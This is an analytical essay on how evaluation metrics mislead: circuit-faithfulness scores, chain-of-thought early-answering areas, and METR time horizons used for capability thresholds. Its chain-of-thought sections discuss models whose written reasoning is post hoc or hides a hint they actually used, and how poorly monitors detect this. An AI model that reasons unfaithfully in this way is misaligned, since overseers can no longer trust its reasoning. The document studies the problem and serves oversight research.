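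The weighting can also reverse a ranking. For example, method X might have a faithfulness of 0 below 1% of the edges and 0.8 from 1% to 50%, while method Y has a faithfulness of 0 up to 5% and 1 from 10% on. Y scores better on both areas, with a CPR of 0.925 against 0.844 and a CMD of 0.074 against 0.155, but only X finds a useful circuit with 5% of the edges or fewer.

On a logarithmic axis, circuits of up to 5% get about 62% of the weight and those of 20% or more get about 28%. X then has an average faithfulness of 0.58 and Y has 0.38. Another library for finding circuits, auto_circuit, documents a function with this option on its *Area under curve* page. The benchmark's published scores fit the linear axis, since random circuits would score about 0.05 on the logarithmic one. As with the log-space AUC, the analyst would have to choose where the logarithmic axis starts.

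Studies that use the benchmark's scores also adopt its weighting of circuit sizes. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a new method has CPRs and CMDs comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG, but this comparison mostly reflects performance on large circuits.

Another option is to report faithfulness at one small circuit size. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this for circuits with 5% of the edges, testing each on the version of the task that produced it and on other versions. The tables showed weak EAP circuits that the faithfulness curves did not. The choice of 5% is arbitrary, which is the problem Mueller and colleagues wanted to avoid, but readers at least know what size the number describes.

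### When the ratio is unstable

Changing the axis or the area can't help if the faithfulness values themselves are unreliable. Faithfulness is a ratio whose denominator is the difference between the full network and the fully replaced one. Researchers design tasks like the Mary-and-John sentences to make this difference large, but on an ordinary question it can be close to zero or negative.

Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They used multiple-choice questions about marketing and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with 386,713 edges. They measured performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. They altered each question by removing the clue that points to the answer.

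| Question | Full model | Full model, altered question | Circuit | Faithfulness ratio | Capped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the circuit is only 0.14 away from the full model, but the denominator is 0.12, so the ratio is above 2. On question 2, the model did better without the clue than with it, so the denominator is negative, and a circuit that does worse than the model did on either version of the question scores above 1. The circuits for questions 1 and 3 miss the full model's performance by more than the gap between the two versions of the question, yet the three ratios average 0.63, which looks like a respectable recovery.

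The capped score in the last column is Wu and Barez's replacement, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

This score is CMD's distance measure applied to one circuit, capped at 1 and reversed so that higher is better. It lies between 0 and 1, so a single extreme value can't dominate an average, and errors in opposite directions can't cancel. A small denominator can still distort the score. Questions 1 and 3 both score zero, although the circuit is 0.14 away from the model on question 1 and 1.09 away on question 3.

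Wu and Barez also tested whether circuits with a higher NDF are more useful. They took 32 sentences on which GPT-2 Small showed a strong gender bias and found ten circuits for each. They then switched off the gender-related features identified in the best and the worst circuit. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 on the model's raw score scale for the best circuits, compared with 0.23 for the worst. The result is good evidence that NDF can separate very good circuits from very bad ones, but it doesn't show that NDF can distinguish between two similar circuits.

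### When the worse circuit scores higher

Geng and colleagues tested that harder choice by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, so the weighting of sizes did not affect the comparison. For each pair, they calculated faithfulness on 100 prompts. They then used another 100 prompts to check how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, in a task about completing years, a correct answer. They counted a misranking when the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the second test.

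The circuits came from four methods, each run 30 times per task. Besides EAP and EAP-IG, these were ACDC, which removes edges whose replacement has little effect, and Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep. The table gives the share of pairs misranked on four tasks in ordinary language models, for three ways of replacing the signals outside the circuit:

| Method | Signals from another prompt | Average signals | Zeros |
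|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With average signals, choosing between two EAP-IG circuits by faithfulness was little better than tossing a coin.

These rates come from Geng and colleagues' main score, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for all possible answers are from the full model's, whereas the benchmark uses a ratio, f. They also tested the difference in raw scores between right and wrong answers, which misranked 16.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from another prompt. For a given task and replacement, f only rescales this difference, so it ranks circuits in the same order. CPR averages f, so the problem affects it too.

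Most of the misranked pairs differed only slightly. With signals from another prompt, the circuit with the higher faithfulness in these pairs agreed with the model less often by an average of only one or two percentage points. On 100 test prompts, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, so some of the pairs may not be misranked. Faithfulness and agreement also measure different things, since a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer and a larger one can leave it unchanged.

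Losses were larger when Geng and colleagues made circuits by hand, swapping some components of a known circuit for others. In the task about years, replacing signals with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. No search method was involved, so the evaluation itself caused the misranking.

Geng and colleagues trace the problem to the replaced signals. Components inside a circuit still receive some inputs from outside it, so a circuit can score well because it still works with the replacements, even if it reproduces the model less closely. They tested this by restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, ranked the better circuit first, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. They had selected pairs whose misranking held up on both sets of prompts,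 and tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, so 96% isn't an estimate of how often restoring signals would correct misrankings in general.

Their measure of the better circuit has a similar limitation. It also replaces the missing signals with signals from other prompts, which gives an advantage to a circuit that performs well with those signals. Still, in 60 of the 100 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single component. A researcher could therefore check whether the order of two circuits stays the same under a different replacement before treating the one with the higher faithfulness as the better explanation.

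## Areas over truncated chains of thought

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People who oversee these models would like to read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if that account is accurate, which differs from what faithfulness means for a circuit. In one common test, researchers cut the reasoning short at successive points, have the model answer each time, and reduce the resulting curve to the area above it.

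### Early answering

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this test as "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. They shortened each chain to zero sentences, then one, then two and so on, and asked the model to answer from what was left. The curve shows how often these early answers matched the model's answer after the full chain. If they match even with no reasoning, the reasoning is probably post hoc, meaning the conclusion came first.

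If a(r) is the share of early answers that match when the model has seen a fraction r of its reasoning, the area over the curve (AOC) is

AOC = ∫ (1 − a(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

An AOC of 0 means the early answers always matched the answer given after the full chain, and an AOC near 1 means they differed until the end. The chains averaged four sentences. Lanham and colleagues calculated an AOC for each chain length, then averaged these, weighting each by the share of chains with that length.

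This weighting makes the result depend on how long a model's chains are. Suppose two models both have an AOC of 0.10 on three-sentence chains and 0.30 on six-sentence chains. If 80% of one model's chains and 20% of the other's have three sentences, and the rest have six, their overall AOCs are 0.14 and 0.26, even though their AOCs are the same at each length.

The results varied widely between tasks:

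| Task | AOC | Accuracy without reasoning | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 82% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 88% | +2.3 |
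| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 96% | +0.8 |

On the last three tasks, the full reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers the model gave with no reasoning, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. These percentages describe only the left end of the curve. AQuA's AOC is below 0.6 because the model's early answers matched its final answer more often as it saw more of its reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues saw little correlation between AOC and the accuracy gained from reasoning. The correlation computed from their published figures is 0.72, but it falls to −0.10 without AQuA, which has both the highest AOC and the largest gain.

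AOC correlates much more closely with accuracy without reasoning (−0.94). On ARC Easy, the model was right about 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two answers had to agree on at least 92% of questions, and no style of reasoning could have produced a high rate of changed answers. Comparing AOCs across tasks therefore mostly shows which tasks the model can do without reasoning.

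A high AOC can also come from guesswork. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured AOC for three newer models on four tasks. Before any extra training, the highest value was 0.572, for a small DeepSeek model on LogiQA. That model answered 26% of the questions correctly, about what it would get by guessing among four options. If a model's answers are close to random, its early answers will rarely match its final one, however much the reasoning contributes.

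### Different curves with the same area

An AOC of 0.5 can describe very different processes:

| How often early answers match the final one | With no reasoning | After a quarter | After three quarters | AOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 100% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0.5 |
| Jumps from 0 to 100% halfway | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Stays at 50% until the very end | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

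In the second case, one step in the middle decides every answer. In the third, half the answers are the same without any reasoning, and the other half change only at the end. Judging by the curves, the reasoning was unnecessary for 0% of answers in the first two cases and 50% in the third.

Even the whole curve is ambiguous, because it averages over many questions. A steady rise could mean that the model gradually becomes more likely to give its final answer on every question, or that it switches to that answer suddenly, at a different point for each question.

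An early answer can also match because the truncated text already states it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, separated these cases by plotting the accuracy of early answers and checking whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. For a 32-billion-parameter model on school mathematics in English, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.75, and about 71% of it came from correct answers that the text had not yet stated. On harder competition problems, the area was 0.18, and only a third of it came from such answers.

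### Agreement or accuracy

Some researchers use the name AOC for a different measurement. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, cut the reasoning at 20% steps and plotted how often the early answer was correct, rather than how often it matched the final one. When the final answer is right, the two measurements are identical. When it is wrong, they can be opposites:

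| Final answer | Answer until the last moment | AOC from agreement | AOC from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | the same | 0 | 0 |
| Right | a different one | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | the same wrong one | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | the right one | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | a different wrong one | 1 | 1 |

Consider a model whose answers stay the same wherever its chain of thought is truncated, and which is right 30% of the time. If the curve measures agreement with its final answers, its area over the curve (AOC) is 0, and its reasoning looks entirely post hoc. If the curve measures accuracy, its AOC is 0.70, and it appears to rely heavily on its reasoning. On competition problems in Swahili, the two smaller models that Liu and colleagues tested almost never gave the right answer, so the area under their accuracy curves was 0.00. The area over those curves would be 1, the maximum.

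Sivakumaran and colleagues used AOC to test a training method meant to make reasoning more faithful. The method rewards a model when other models, given only part of its reasoning, reach the same answer. With this reward alone, the AOC of Qwen3-14B on one set of hard puzzles rose from 0.580 to 0.665, but its accuracy fell from 31.3% to 28.4%. A fall in accuracy can raise this kind of AOC by itself. The full method, which also trains the model on correct answers, gives better evidence because it raised both AOC, to 0.626, and accuracy, to 33.3%.

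The size of these AOCs is still puzzling. If the original model had never been more accurate with partial reasoning than with all of it (31.3%), its AOC would have been at least 0.687. Either the model was often more accurate when its reasoning was cut short, or the researchers rescaled the curve.

### Tests of the tests

Testing whether such scores measure faithfulness requires reasoning already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such reasoning by altering what models believe. Suppose one copy of a model believes that Rihanna is a researcher, and another believes that she is a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but "because she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first copy. For that copy, a good measure should score this explanation higher than "because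 she is a lawyer."

Zaman and Srivastava found that all the measures they tested, including early answering, often failed to beat random choice. Wang and colleagues cite the same work as finding that early answering is among the most reliable measures. Both can be true, because early answering could be more reliable than most of the other measures and still often fail to beat random choice.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, instead tested how well automatic signals predicted human judgements. Annotators had labelled about 1,300 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The study didn't test AOC itself. The closest signal was prefix instability, the average change in the model's answer probabilities as each step is added. Like AOC, it is low when the model settles on an answer early. Another signal measured how much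 the probability of the final answer changed when they removed one step.

Both signals pointed the wrong way. Chains with high scores, which should have been the faithful ones, were more often unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover its answer when a step is missing, whereas a rationalisation may need every step. Even after they reversed the signals, neither did as well as simply checking whether the final answer was wrong:

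| Signal of unfaithfulness | AUC, all answers | AUC, right answers | AUC, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Language model as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

A wrong answer isn't a usable detector of unfaithfulness, because someone has to know the right answer to spot a wrong one. The lead that wrong answers had over the step-removal signal could also be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini, which read each chain and rated how unfaithful it was, was the only automatic measure detectably better than guessing on wrong answers, but it too did worse on them.

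### What a pooled AUC hides

The first column of AUCs pools right and wrong answers. An AUC is the share of pairs that a signal ranks correctly, so we can work out which pairs it counts. In the labelled data, 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains end in a wrong answer, as do 281 of the 963 faithful ones. That gives four kinds of pair:

| Unfaithful chain ends in | Faithful chain ends in | Share of pairs |
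|---|---|---|
| a wrong answer | a right answer | 48.5% |
| a right answer | a right answer | 22.3% |
| a wrong answer | a wrong answer | 20.0% |
| a right answer | a wrong answer | 9.2% |

A signal that detects only whether an answer is wrong ranks every pair in the first row correctly and every pair in the last row incorrectly. It ties on every pair in the other two rows, and each tie counts half. Its AUC is therefore 0.485 + 0.112 + 0.100 = 0.697, even though it can't separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning among right answers or among wrong ones. Comparisons between two wrong answers make up a fifth of the total, so a signal can fail on all of them and still have a respectable AUC.

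That fifth matters a great deal to an overseer, because a model's reasoning helps in finding out why it made a mistake only if the reasoning describes what the model actually did.

The audit's annotators could probably see whether each answer was right, which may have influenced their labels. The share of unfaithful chains that ended in wrong answers also changed between versions of the data, from 52% in an earlier version to about 69% in the one Angdembay and colleagues used. The groups are small, so the automatic measures could have a modest ability on wrong answers that went undetected, and for step removal the 95% interval reaches 0.598.

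Separate curves for right and wrong answers avoid this kind of pooling. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) does this for programs that predict which reasoning steps matter. On wrong answers, models trained for the task had higher precision than untrained judges at every level of recall. On right answers, precision was close to the base rate for all of them, and the trained models had no clear lead. Pooling can also mix easy and hard problems. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) avoids that by calculating an AUC for each problem from several attempts at it, then averaging the AUCs.

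### Committing early and saying so late

A model that settles on an answer early may state it immediately or keep writing as if it were undecided. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured when a model commits to an answer and when its text states that answer. They read the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal activations after each step and counted the model as committed once that probability passed 0.3. Their alignment score is the share of steps at which the model has both committed to the answer and stated it, or has done neither.

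Three invented ten-step chains show how the two can differ:

| Model commits at step | Text states the answer at step | Committed by halfway | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | yes | 90% |
| 2 | 10 | yes | 20% |
| 9 | 10 | no | 90% |

Across 56 combinations of model and test set, the correlation between alignment and the share of chains committed by halfway was 0.048. For a sample of that size, the 95% interval is about −0.2 to 0.3, which rules out a strong correlation but not a weak one. The share committed by halfway resembles early answering, but Li and colleagues measured it from activations rather than by cutting the text. It also excludes chains that commit early to a wrong answer.

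Alignment averaged 62% and tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42. That link depends on one test set, a planning task called ProsQA. Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09.

### What the AOC can still show

A low AOC based on agreement is good evidence that the model didn't need most of its written reasoning to reach its answer. The reasoning may still be accurate, as Lanham and colleagues point out. A model could do a sum internally and then write out the same sum.

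If the model isn't guessing, a high AOC suggests that its answer depends on the chain of thought, but the chain may still omit the real reason for the answer. Angdembay and colleagues took questions that models had answered wrongly, added a hint towards the right answer, and kept the chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. These chains tended to score higher for faithfulness on the step-removal measure than chains from questions the model had solved unaided. The solved questions were probably easier, which would explain some of the difference.

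AOC is more useful for comparing versions of one model on the same questions. Wang and colleagues prevented a Llama model from looking back at the question while it wrote its answer, which forced it to rely more on its reasoning. On ARC Easy, this deliberate change raised AOC from 0.029 to 0.266, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 92.2% before and 93.4% after. Such comparisons would be easier to interpret if papers also reported how often the answer stays the same with no reasoning, separately for right and wrong final answers. This would need no extra runs, because the test already collects those answers. Lanham and colleagues used only the no-reasoning measurement when they compared models of different sizes, to save computation. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one.

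## Time horizons, repeated attempts and capability thresholds

METR, a nonprofit, tests AI agents that can write code, run it and act on the result. It plots each agent's success rate against task length, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, and reduces the curve to a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given probability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though it usually finishes such tasks much faster than a person would.

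### The success curve

Until late 2026, METR used about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each agent typically attempts each task eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve for each agent:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to p and solving for t gives

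p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the 50% horizon is h. At p = 0.8 it equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). When the curve is steep (large β), the two horizons are close together.

The newest figures come from a longer set of tasks that METR introduced in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

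An earlier estimate put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

### Two horizons, two rankings

Suppose model A has a 50% horizon (h) of 8 hours and a slope (β) of 0.6, close to that of Opus 4.6, while model B has an h of 6 hours and a β of 1. A has the longer 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is 0.8 hours, shorter than B's 1.5 hours.

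| Task length | Success of A | Success of B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 78% | 86% |
| 3.9 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 40% | 27% |

The curves cross at about 3.9 hours, where both models succeed 61% of the time. B has the longer time horizon at any reliability above 61%, and A has the longer one below that. For one-hour jobs, B is the better choice because it fails on 14% of them, while A fails on 22%.

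Real agents' curves may not cross like this. When METR tested different ways of fitting the data, it got the best predictions for held-out tasks by giving every agent the same β. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same on all but one of 12 measures. With a shared β, no two curves can cross, and every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon. These results suggest that there are too few tasks to measure each agent's slope well, so two agents that swap places between the 50% and 80% rankings may have done so by chance. The results don't prove that all agents have the same slope.

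### Twelve hours, or seven, or five

In January 2026, METR published a list of the time-horizon method's limits by one of the method's main developers, who complained that people overstate how precise the horizons are. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the developer had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Few tasks were longer than two hours, and human completion times for most of the long ones were estimated rather than measured.

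Because there are too few long tasks, the result depends on the shape of the fitted curve, as it did for the radiologists who supplied data for only part of the ROC axis. METR found that its fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR also tested the effect of changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical agent was strictly better than the real one. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there is little data to correct it.

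Other reasonable changes to the analysis matter as much:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

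The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from five public machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are genuine and the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

The adjustment for errors in human times is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. The longest times on the list are therefore likely to be overestimates. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It couldn't rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60% for the most capable models.

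All five values are inside the published interval, the last one barely. METR replied to its critics that its main result was the rate of growth, not any single model's horizon. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor leaves that rate unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. Systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that grows with task length could still change the doubling time, and the public data can't rule one out. Such an error could arise if, for instance, METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers.

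### The disputed 80% horizon

METR conceded in its January list that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a shallower slope and a lower 80% horizon, even if its performance on short tasks is unchanged. METR called the 80% figure something of an afterthought and said a more flexible curve would be better for anyone with enough tasks.

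*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are too long by an order of magnitude because they are calculated for tasks of typical difficulty. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it.

METR fits its curve to results from easy and hard tasks together, with length as the only explanatory variable, so the curve directly estimates the average success rate over all tasks of each length. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon as the point where this average equals p. The critic's objection would hold if the curve instead gave the success rate on a typical task of each length, which differs from the average. METR's alternative curves also mostly move the 80% horizons in the opposite direction from the one the critic argues for, raising them by as much as 100%. The critic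 accepts that the dispute has little effect on forecasts, shifting them by no more than about a year.

Horizons at higher reliabilities cannot currently be measured. For models A and B, the formula gives 99% horizons of 14 seconds and 3.6 minutes, but these numbers come from the assumed shape of the curve. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If such faults made 2% of tasks impossible, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

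The same thing can happen at 80% in ordinary work, where many requests are vague or impossible. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how agents perform inside AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't make those extrapolations, and company jobs differ from METR's tasks in more than length, but the gap is far too big for curve fitting to explain. METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

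Task type can matter more than length, even within one company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs for running models. A single time horizon for both kinds of job would not accurately describe the agents' performance on either.

### What ten times longer means

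On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in time horizon looks like the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it is, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for the AI systems from which ones solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to the time humans take.

Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new curves predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, though much of the gain came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

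They propose a plot that avoids the conversion by showing each system's success rate at fixed task lengths, such as 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, against its release date. Readers can then see whether a longer horizon came with a real rise in success. In the flat region, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes nearly coincide, so a system's horizon can move from one length to the other while its success rates barely change. Nobody yet knows whether tasks that take weeks contain another flat region or a steep one.

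### Where the model and human curves meet

Human experts also fail more often on longer tasks, so some critics have proposed defining the horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve meets the human one. This definition avoids the arbitrary choice of a 50% or 80% success rate. It also produced the figure in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 840,000 years.

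Such results are easy to produce when the two slopes are similar. Suppose human success follows the same kind of curve, with an h of 4 hours and a β of 0.5. Model B's curve meets the human curve at 9 hours, and model A's meets it at 256 hours. If A's slope were 0.52 instead of 0.6, its curve would meet the human curve at 268 million hours, or about 30,000 years. At a slope of 0.5, the two curves would never meet.

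METR accepts that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. But the measure depends on the difference between two slopes, which are the least reliable part of the fit. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths because people often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Including those failures in the human curve would lower it and make the model look better by comparison.

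### More than one attempt

A time horizon describes performance on a single attempt. A user may be able to run an agent many times and keep whatever works, so researchers also plot the share of tasks solved at least once against the number of attempts.

Suppose model C always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while model D has a 10% chance of solving any given task on each attempt. With repeated attempts, C's share of solved tasks stays at 60%, while D's rises to 1 − 0.9^k after k attempts. D's share is 10% after one attempt, 57% after eight and 61% after nine, when it overtakes C's.

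Repeated attempts only help a user who can recognise a correct result. An attacker who can test whether an exploit works should therefore prefer D, while someone who has to act on the first answer without checking it should prefer C. D is also a poor choice when several runs must all succeed, since it has only a 1% chance of passing two in a row.

Real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume that it solves the mixed tasks half the time, we can compare it with an agent that solves every task half the time:

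| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like GPT-5 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

An agent that succeeds on half its attempts at every task of a given length has the same 50% horizon as one that always solves half of those tasks and never solves the rest. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often all of an agent's runs on a task ended the same way. This happened for 83% of agent-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if METR's curve gave the right chance of success for each task and the runs were independent. Extra attempts therefore help less than we would calculate from the horizon alone.

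However, eight failed runs are weak evidence that an agent "always fails". An agent with a 10% chance of success at each attempt would fail all eight 43% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 attempts. A short test can therefore miss a rare but dangerous ability. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) lists other ways in which repeated runs can mislead, including errors in the human times and leaving out tasks based on the results of the runs.

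### Does training trade breadth for reliability?

The best-known crossing of this kind is between base models, which are trained only to predict text, and the same models after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared such pairs on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems at the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at finding solutions the base models could already reach, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

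Later the same year, Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* that a model trained for longer on a wider range of tasks beat its base model even at large numbers of attempts, and solved some tasks that the base model never solved. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce the crossing, which may depend on how long and how broadly developers train.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether base models' successes after many attempts reflected correct reasoning. When a competition problem has a whole-number answer, a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models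 on competition mathematics even at large numbers of attempts. This correction matters less for tasks where any working result will do, such as writing a program that passes a thorough set of tests.

### What a threshold has to state

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold based on success rates needs a task length, a reliability and a number of attempts. Changing any of them can change which model crosses it:

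| Threshold | Models above it | Models below it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of one-hour tasks, one attempt | B (86%) | A (78%) |
| 50% of seven-hour tasks, one attempt | A (52%) | B (46%) |
| 50% of a fixed set of tasks, one attempt | C (60%) | D (10%) |
| 50% of the same set, ten attempts | C (60%), D (65%) | none |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) has a threshold of this kind. Anthropic tested whether the model could solve more than half of a set of hard software problems, each expected to take a person over four hours. The model's average over ten runs was below that threshold, which sets the reliability at 50% for tasks of over four hours. Despite the ten runs, the test assumes one attempt, because averaging runs gives the success rate of a single try. A model that averaged 40% would count as below the threshold, but given ten attempts at each problem it might solve anywhere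 from 40% to 99% of them, depending on whether it succeeds on the same ones each time.

That score was only one input to a broader threshold, which Anthropic described as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework described its "High" level for AI self-improvement as an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Neither description includes a success rate or a number of attempts.

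People can read the same evidence very differently when a threshold is written in prose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a development goal, but it has the same form as a safety threshold. Two months later, according to Udinmwen, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help.

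That figure suggests that OpenAI would still be well short of the goal if it had required a 50% success rate, without help, on such tasks lasting several days. But OpenAI's definition lets a system qualify by finishing some long tasks with a person directing it, so a reader who knew only that the goal had been met could easily overestimate what the agents do alone.

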